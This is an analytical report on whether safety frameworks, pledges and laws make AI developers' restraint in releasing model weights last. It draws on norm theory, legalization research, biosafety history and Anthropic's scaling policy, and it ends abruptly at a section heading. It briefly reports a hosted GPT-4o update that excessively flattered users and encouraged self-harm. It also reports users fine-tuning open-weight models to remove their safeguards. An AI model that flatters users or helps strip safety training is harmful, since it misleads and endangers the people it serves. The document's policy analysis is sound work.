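# Writing AI release restraint into safety frameworks, pledges and law

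## What is release restraint, and what does it mean to write it into a rule?

Release restraint is a developer's decision to withhold, delay or limit access to an AI model because of the harm its release could do. At first each company relied on its own judgement, but since 2023 companies and governments have put parts of the practice in writing. Developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A group of AI companies made a public pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The European Union has the AI Act, and California and New York have state laws. Several of these texts also protect the opposite practice, open release, by exempting openly published models from some duties.

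Whether writing restraint into a rule makes it last depends on the law, on how norms gain and lose influence, and on the technical question of what a developer gives away when it publishes a model.

### Weights, and why publication is final

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it treats each part of its input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights therefore capture what the model has learned. Learning them takes enormous computing resources, but they can be copied with a download, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run the model and alter it.

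Developers can grant access by degrees. The most closed option is to keep a model inside the company. Under hosted access, users send requests over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's machines, and the weights stay there. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own data. A developer could go further and give the weights to a vetted group of users. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest this for some high-stakes uses. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most definitions of open source also require other materials, such as training code and information about the data.

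A developer can reverse an update to a model it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users now download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI can stop distributing that model, which would make it harder to find, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

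Safeguards are also hard to keep in place once a model's weights are released. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, and whoever runs the weights can switch them off. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard inside the weights, where fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have tuned to disable safeguards, and hundreds of such variants of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Fine-tuning that looks harmless can also weaken safety training by accident. A more promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Several teams have reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, though another team found one version of the method ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will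 undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering difficult.

Licence terms do not reliably prevent prohibited uses of open-weight models either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can therefore still publish them later, but it can never take them back once they are published. Restraint keeps a given capability out of general circulation only as long as every developer with a comparable model continues to withhold its weights, because a single release is enough to put the capability into circulation.

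### Training compute as a legal yardstick

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models need a threshold that a developer can check before anyone has tested what the model can do. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the floating point operation as a common measure of this computation.

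A rule of thumb gives the size of the figure. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, so this model would just qualify. The California and New York laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. To reach that threshold on the same text, the model would need more than 800 billion weights.

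Crossing a compute threshold of this kind triggers duties but does not by itself forbid anyone to publish. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on ability with little compute. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability each year.

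### Two norms in competition

The case for restraint is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that models are becoming more capable. If a model turns out to help people make a pathogen, its developer can cut them off only if it hasn't published the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by six months to a year. It also reports that in OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical troubleshooting knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

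The open-release norm is the expectation that developers should publish models for others to use, study and modify. The main argument for it is that if a few companies hold all the advanced models, everyone else depends on them. In July 2026 thirty-two companies and industry bodies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made this case in a joint statement to American policymakers. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that open weights strengthen competition, free users from reliance on one provider, and give defenders against cyberattacks models as good as the attackers'. They granted that the risks are "real and distinct" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies, but rejected prohibition. Several of them sell the chips, servers and cloud services on which open models run, which is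 a reason to read the statement with some care, but people with less commercial interest also support the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier. For instance, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could examine a near-frontier model directly.

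One developer can hold to both norms. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and the company published the weights after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. OpenAI was reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Its conclusion had some basis, since open models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did about as well on the biology test. But the baseline for comparison changes whenever anyone publishes another model. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

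### How a norm takes hold

Political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how norms spread, examines women's suffrage and the laws of war and describes a three-stage life cycle.

In the emergence stage, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker behind the Red Cross, had to convince commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. Many emerging norms never get past this stage. If a critical mass of states is persuaded, the norm passes a tipping point and enters a cascade, in which states adopt it quickly because others have and they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eight decades before 1930, and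 about forty-eight did in the two decades after. The final stage is internalization, when people follow the norm without debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but add that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make land mines. This condition matters more for AI than the fraction does, because every developer able to publish frontier model weights is critical to release restraint, and a cascade among all the others would achieve little. The comparison has limits, since the theory concerns states and most AI developers are companies, though Finnemore and Sikkink note that legal scholars have found similar cascades within countries.

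Institutionalization, the writing of a norm into specific rules and organizations, usually comes late in the emergence stage. It helps bring on a cascade by settling what the norm is and what counts as a breach, and by giving supporters procedures for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm can also cascade without it. Women's suffrage cascaded in much the same way in Latin America, where a regional body had taken it up, and in places with no such body. The existence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that a norm has spread.

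### How a norm weakens

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argued that whether an open challenge damages a norm depends on what the challengers dispute. Early research on norm erosion had treated any such challenge as damage. Challengers may dispute how a norm applies, meaning whether it covers a situation and what it requires there, or they may dispute its validity, meaning whether anyone should be bound by it at all. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, illustrate the difference with generic drugs. A government that wants a wider exemption from drug patents during a health emergency is disputing how the norm applies, while a campaigner who denies that patents should cover medicines is disputing its validity.

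Disputes over how to apply a norm often make it clearer. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its junta refused foreign help, France's foreign minister invoked the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states must step in when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities. Other governments rejected the idea, and the dispute established that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters. But disputes over whether a norm is right can accompany its decline. The International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling in 1982, the United States backed it with threats of trade sanctions, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The argument then shifted from how to apply the ban to whether it was right, and the ban weakened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm to be eroding when breaches become widespread and people stop calling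 them breaches.

*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparison of six cases, supports the distinction but adds that a norm stays robust only if disputes about its application do not become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, challengers went on to attack the norm's validity when they saw the institutions behind it as procedurally unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. Attacks on validity can also backfire if they provoke a reaction strong enough to rally support for the norm.

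Researchers disagree about whether precise wording helps. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view that clear, specific norms are more effective. Panke and Petersohn studied cases where a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. They found that precise norms disappear when circumstances change, because nobody can reinterpret them to fit, while vague norms survive in stable settings. Their finding about precise norms may apply to a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is about as precise as a rule can be, because AI is not a stable setting.

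In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) doubt that norms often die. They re-examined four norms said to have died, including those against torture and mercenaries, and found that they had instead become obsolete, been replaced or been modified. In their view, norms belong to wider structures that sustain them, and norms can survive even widespread non-compliance.

Both kinds of dispute are easy to find in AI. One question of application is whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. The claim that a release adds no marginal risk because a rival's model is already out also appears to concern application. But if some rival has always just published, that exception always applies, and the dispute over application becomes permanent. The claim that developers should never hold back weights on grounds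 of risk challenges the norm's validity. Percy and Sandholtz's reassurance is also weaker here than elsewhere. The norm against torture can recover after a government breaks it, and a norm of restraint might recover too, but the published weights would still be in circulation.

### Embedding and durability

Embedding means writing a norm into a rule that specifies duties. This is broader than Finnemore and Sikkink's institutionalization because it includes rules that a company writes for itself. Safety frameworks, pledges and laws differ first in who can change them.

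| Instrument | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A developer's safety framework | The developer |
| Public pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | The signatories, any of which can walk away |
| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, through a new round of drafting |
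| Statute | The EU AI Act; the California and New York laws | The legislature |
| Executive order | President Biden's order on AI (2023) | The president in office |

The rows run roughly in order of increasing legal force, but a measure with more legal force can still be shorter-lived. Biden's order imposed reporting duties on developers of advanced models, which no pledge could do, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it. Some companies' safety frameworks remained in place after that.

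Durability means how long restraint continues in practice once it puts developers at a disadvantage, rather than how long the text stays in force. Scholars of norms have no agreed measure of strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists legal character, compliance and concordance (roughly, how far actors agree on the norm) among the dimensions in use, and attributes competing conclusions to differences in which dimensions scholars choose. For release restraint, compliance under pressure is the most suitable measure, because only the decision to publish or withhold changes what is in circulation.

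A written rule and actual restraint can each exist without the other. In 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework was still in force, but it did not commit Meta to disclose anything, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had followed it. Six months after Biden's order ended, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, the United States then had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models.

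Restraint is also hard to observe from outside. A company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private whether or not it thinks releasing them is dangerous, so years of closed releases may reflect only that incentive. Restraint is easier to recognize when a developer holds back despite the risk of losing customers, revenue or reputation.

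## Why might a written rule make restraint last longer?

A developer that loses out by withholding a model has a reason to reconsider whenever the losses grow. If its restraint rests only on its own judgement, it can reverse the decision in a single meeting. A written rule can make that reversal slower, more public or more damaging to the developer. The effect depends on the kind of rule, and written rules also have weaknesses.

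### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists compare rules by how closely they resemble fully developed law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three properties to make this comparison. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the states or other actors it addresses. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes add to it.

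A rule can have a lot of one of these properties and little of another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories expressly declined to make it binding. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, is binding but vague, and it works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what counts as a conspiracy in restraint of trade. On its own, a developer's safety framework is closest to the Helsinki accord, because it may be detailed but gives outsiders no legal claim if the company ignores it.

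Abbott and colleagues point out that once a commitment is law, a party can't simply say that keeping it no longer suits its interests. The party has to argue from the rule's text, purpose and exceptions. Law thus shifts disputes from whether restraint is right to how it applies, and disputes about application usually do less damage to a norm.

Drafters can weaken an obligation with an escape clause. Most arms control agreements include one copied from the 1963 test ban, which lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions, for instance in wartime, but it defines them closely and a court supervises their use. A competitor clause is also an escape clause, since it relaxes a duty when another developer has released a comparable model or is about to. How much it weakens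 the duty depends largely on whether the developer decides for itself that the rival's model is comparable.

Precision matters most where delegation is low, because if no court or agency interprets a vague rule, the actors it should restrain will interpret it themselves, probably in their own favour. But a precise rule isn't necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour: an instruction to drive slowly may slow them down, while a speed limit of 55 will not. Similarly, a duty that starts at 10^26 training operations doesn't apply to a developer that uses 9 × 10^25.

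Panke and Petersohn found that precise norms disappear when circumstances change. AI lawmakers therefore seem to face a choice between a precise threshold that goes out of date and a vague standard that developers can bend. Delegation could help them avoid both problems. Abbott and colleagues describe combining imprecise rules with strong courts or agencies as a common and effective response to uncertainty, because the authority can fill in the details as it learns. This combination looks the most promising for frontier AI, though it needs an agency with enough staff and expertise to keep up.

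None of this guarantees compliance. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers can study whether legalization improves it. They also don't assume that harder law is better. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) stress that although hard law has advantages, states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements. A soft rule can also harden. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and two years later governments added the much more precise Montreal Protocol.

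### Credibility, assurance and staff

A developer can easily promise to withhold dangerous models when it may not have any yet. Keeping the promise is harder once it has one and is losing customers to a rival. Economists call a commitment credible if the party that made it will still find it worth keeping at that point. A rule can make the promise credible by penalizing a breach or by giving someone else the power to change the rule. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it wants to release a model. It can also abandon a public pledge at any time, although people will notice. It can escape a statute only by persuading a legislature to change it, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to object.

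Credibility also affects what rivals do. Some developers may hold back only if they trust the others to do the same, since a single release puts the capability into circulation anyway. This is an assurance problem, and a rule that binds all of them can solve it if each can see that the others are complying.

Voluntary schemes often fail to assure firms that others will do their part. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard as the main difficulties. Firms may benefit from other firms' efforts without contributing, those with the worst records may join for cover, and members may adopt a standard in form while skimping on the work. Law removes the choice of whether to join, but only within its jurisdiction, so a state law offers no assurance about a developer that the state's courts can't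 reach.

Rules also create jobs and routines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires the institutions it supports to register a biosafety committee if they do genetic engineering. According to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed requirements (2026), these institutions must also report serious accidents and violations within thirty days, and exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. Members of the public can request the reports. People who serve on the committees learn to recognize breaches, and some gain a professional interest in keeping the rule. The committees also change the default, because a risky experiment that would otherwise go ahead unless somebody objected has to wait for approval.

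### How rules decay

The most visible way for a rule to fail is repeal, which ended President Biden's order on AI. Other failures are harder to see because a rule of some kind stays in place.

A rule can be weakened before it is adopted, when the people who will have to comply bargain over the draft and the version that passes requires less of them. In May 2024 the White House issued new rules on risky pathogen research that covered more studies than the old ones but were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A diluted rule may last a long time because it burdens nobody much, so its staying in force is poor evidence that restraint has lasted.

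Drift occurs when a rule's wording stays the same while the world changes. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) gives an example. In early 2013, the US health department adopted a special review for experiments that make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. At about the same time, people in China began dying of another strain, H7N9, which the review did not cover. The department extended the review to H7N9 that August. Six months is quick, and it required an agency that was paying attention and had the authority to act. A compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. It can miss dangerous models, and as computing gets cheaper, it may also come to cover models that worry nobody.

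A developer can change what a written rule requires by reinterpreting it, even if the text stays the same. For example, a framework might require a developer to halt if its model gives significant help to someone making a weapon. The developer can decide that the help isn't significant, or that the test that revealed it was unrealistic. That judgment may be correct, so it is difficult for outsiders to police this way of weakening a rule.

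Finally, regulators may fail to enforce a rule because they lack money, evidence or political support. Each unanswered breach makes the next one easier to defend, so the norm can erode while the text remains in force.

### A worked example

Whether a penalty keeps a developer from publishing a model's weights can depend on the penalty's size. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would lose $300 million in business by withholding the weights, and that it cares only about money. With no rule, it publishes. It also publishes if it is certain to be fined $1 million, because it would still be $299 million better off.

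Now suppose that the fine is 3% of the developer's annual turnover of $20 billion, and that the regulator imposes it with probability 0.6:

fine = 0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

expected fine = 0.6 × $600 million = $360 million

The expected fine is $60 million more than the cost of withholding, so the developer holds back. It would do so at any probability above 0.5.

Most developers care about something besides money. Let *S* be the value a developer places on the harm it prevents by withholding, *C* the cost of withholding, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of paying it. The developer withholds if

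*S* + *pF* > *C*

Suppose this developer puts *S* at $320 million, so it withholds even without a fine. If a rival then publishes comparable weights, anyone who wants the capability can download the rival's model. Withholding now prevents much less harm, and *S* falls to, say, $20 million. The expected fine stays the same, because neither the developer's turnover nor the law has changed.

| Penalty for publishing | *S* + *pF* before the rival's release | *S* + *pF* after the rival's release |
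|---|---|---|
| None | $320 million: withholds | $20 million: publishes |
| $1 million, certain | $321 million: withholds | $21 million: publishes |
| $600 million, probability 0.6 | $680 million: withholds | $380 million: withholds |

Sincere voluntary restraint therefore depends on a safety benefit that a rival can largely remove, while restraint enforced by a big enough fine does not. In theory, this is the best reason to expect law to outlast company policy. But in the bottom right-hand cell, the fine keeps the developer from publishing after most of the safety benefit has gone, which gives the developer a strong reason to lobby for repeal or for a competitor clause.

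The example assumes that the law forbids publication, but many rules only require tests or reports. It also holds *p* constant, although a regulator may hesitate to punish a company for publishing something people can already get elsewhere. If *p* fell to 0.45, the expected fine would be $270 million, and the developer would publish. A competitor clause could reduce *p* to zero. The cost of withholding might rise as customers leave for the rival's free model, or fall if the rival has already taken the market. The example also omits lawsuits, reputation and the years an appeal can take.

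The expected fine also depends on the company's revenue. A well-funded start-up with revenue of $500 million would face an expected fine of only $9 million for the same release, so a penalty based on revenue may do little to restrain a developer with highly advanced models but relatively low revenue.

### Recombinant DNA: the rule outlived most of the restraint

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed that most of the work could go ahead under suitable containment, and NIH issued guidelines the following year. Scientists thus used a written rule to end their moratorium and do the research carefully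 instead of abstaining from it.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the moratorium did. In August 2026, nearly fifty years after introducing them, NIH proposed a successor that would cover biohazards in general (*Request for Comment*, 2026). Their legal basis is modest, since they bind institutions as a condition of NIH funding and do not reach a company that takes no NIH money. But losing NIH grants is a serious threat to a university that depends on them, and the local committees give the rule a permanent staff. The draft would keep the funding condition and the committees, and would apply to all biohazard research at any institution that NIH funds, including projects paid for by someone else.

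Much less of the original restraint survived. NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly in their first decade as the disasters people had feared failed to occur, and experiments that had once needed elaborate containment became routine. This was probably the right outcome, and an institution may last partly because it can loosen its own rules when the evidence changes. But NIH could also have tightened the guidelines again, and laboratories would have had to stop. A developer that relaxes its policy and publishes a model's weights cannot make people stop using them by tightening the policy again.

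### Gain-of-function research: restraint outlived the rules

The gain-of-function research that worries regulators makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. In late 2011 a US advisory board reviewed two papers whose authors had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. By then, Epstein writes, NIH had drafted a framework for deciding which studies to fund. As at Asilomar, the prospect of a written rule helped to end the voluntary restraint.

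The government went further in October 2014. After accidents at two of its agencies, including shipments of live anthrax, it stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause applied to every federal funder, so researchers could not take a proposal to another agency. Agency heads could grant exceptions only for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after three years.

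The health department replaced the pause with a review of proposals to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, but it reviewed only four projects while the framework was active. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the department's preparedness office, shows that reviewers accepted two influenza projects with changes and turned down the pandemic-pathogen parts of two others. The small number of reviews is hard to interpret, because scientists may have stopped proposing such work or proposals may have failed to reach the reviewers. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer, so the body that wanted to support a project also judged whether the rule covered it. Reason (2025) criticizes the Biden administration's later policy for leaving funding agencies with the same power.

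That later policy, from May 2024, expanded oversight but dropped the earlier principle that Epstein considers most important. Under that principle, in place since 2013, the government refused to fund the creation of an enhanced virus unless something like it could arise naturally, reasoning that there was little to gain from studying a threat that only a laboratory would produce. Dropping the principle had no practical effect, because the new policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 and never did. On 5 May, after institutions had prepared to comply, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

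The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late, and is stricter than any earlier policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reconstructing an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare their work outside the policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

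NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the 2025 suspension in place until the agency has written its own requirements. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that this left 40 projects on hold in September. About half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A rule that overreaches in this way can lose supporters. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter controls, who worries that officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the broad prohibitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

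Epstein lists nine government policies and laws on this kind of research between 2012 and 2024, and two more have followed. Nearly all came from the executive branch, which made them easy to replace. Yet restraint has tightened over the period, so frequent rule changes don't necessarily mean that restraint is failing. The blanket pauses were the most effective measures because they left little room for interpretation. For example, the 2014 pause led the funder of the two influenza projects to redirect the projects' money to other work.

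All these measures rely on federal money. Epstein notes that covering privately funded research would take new regulations or a new law, and the 2026 policy can only encourage institutions without federal funding to follow it, with a warning about their future eligibility. This seriously limits the analogy, because most frontier AI developers rely on private investment and sales. A government that wanted the same influence over them would need a penalty that does not depend on grants.

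### Responsible Care: a promise without sanctions

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was close to an experiment in restraint without a legal penalty. The industry's trade association launched it in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. The association required its members to adopt six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but the codes set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. The association had not expelled any member for falling short.

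King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 did by 1996. Because the chemicals varied enormously in danger, King and Lenox weighted 246 of them by toxicity. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year and compared this with what it did emit:

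relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They standardized these scores and averaged them across each firm's facilities. They then measured how much each firm improved from year to year, adjusting for its size, its public visibility and how dirty its line of business was.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, though they also had the most to learn from the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox are cautious about this result because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude only that they found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. Their data covered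 only emissions, so the programme may have helped with accidents or product handling.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, members kept cutting at roughly their previous pace while non-members sped up, possibly because Responsible Care directed public attention to them. King and Lenox describe membership as a potential smoke screen, since good and bad performers look alike when every member adopts the same code. Safety frameworks could have the same effect if outsiders can see only that a developer has one.

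Self-regulation worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Rees credits with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, its members competed less, and it had the backing of a government regulator. Twice the institute gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The chemical industry eventually moved toward this model, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compliance and auditing under Responsible Care as mandatory.

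Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but its companies compete much harder. It also has no equivalent of the emissions records that King and Lenox used to measure the gap between membership and performance. They could measure it only because federal law made chemical plants report what they released, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Five questions for any instrument

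Five questions help to predict whether a rule will restrain a developer when restraint becomes expensive.

1. What does it forbid? A developer can carry out every test and file every report that a rule requires and still publish the weights, unless the rule also says when it must not.
2. Who can change it? The answer should cover the people who write guidance and set thresholds as well as those who can repeal the text, since they can weaken a rule with much less publicity.
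3. What does a breach cost? The figure that matters is the expected penalty, which may be far below the legal maximum, set against what the developer would lose by withholding.
4. Who checks? A useful checker can see the evidence without relying on the developer's summary, and has nothing to gain from the release.
5. Does the duty lapse when a rival releases a comparable model? If it does, someone has to decide what counts as comparable, and a developer that makes this decision for itself can release itself from the duty.

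## Have developers' own safety frameworks held?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organization GovAI. Of all the written rules on AI, these frameworks bear most directly on the decision to release a model, and developers can also rewrite them most easily. Anthropic's policy is the most useful to follow because the company has published nine versions of it and removed its central promise in February 2026.

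### How a test result becomes a decision

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. The hard part is deciding whether a model has reached the threshold.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. Staff first write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how Meta plans to deploy it, and they choose comparable models to measure it against. They then usually test a version without safeguards to find out how much harm it could do. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to rate the model's risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". The rating determines which safeguards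 the model needs. After adding them, staff estimate the remaining risk, and one of the two executives approves the deployment or asks for more tests or safeguards.

Much of this is judgement, since Meta has no fixed set of tests and counts a model as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes the company has worked through in advance. The people who judge also have a stake in the answer. The director is responsible for both updating and carrying out the framework, and works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* describes Wang as driving Meta's AI decisions.

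Anthropic spreads the power a little more widely. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

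Nobody outside Anthropic can veto an amendment, and the policy sets no penalty for breaching it. (Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document.) The policy does let employees report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

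The early versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 dealt mainly with models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them later. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

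The first year went fairly well, with some lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed where it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin between current models and the threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses had mattered little for safety, which is plausible. But the new version of the policy also extended the testing deadline from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Both changes had reasonable explanations, such as giving staff time for better tests, but they also show how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

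A more serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. The company could not determine whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the safeguards anyway. They include separate models, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, as well as tighter security around the weights. This is the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior, because the company could have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

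The same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. ASL-3 already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all insiders whom a state had compromised and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That may well be right, and an outside regulator might have accepted the argument, but Anthropic could make the change without persuading a regulator.

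### The 2026 rewrite

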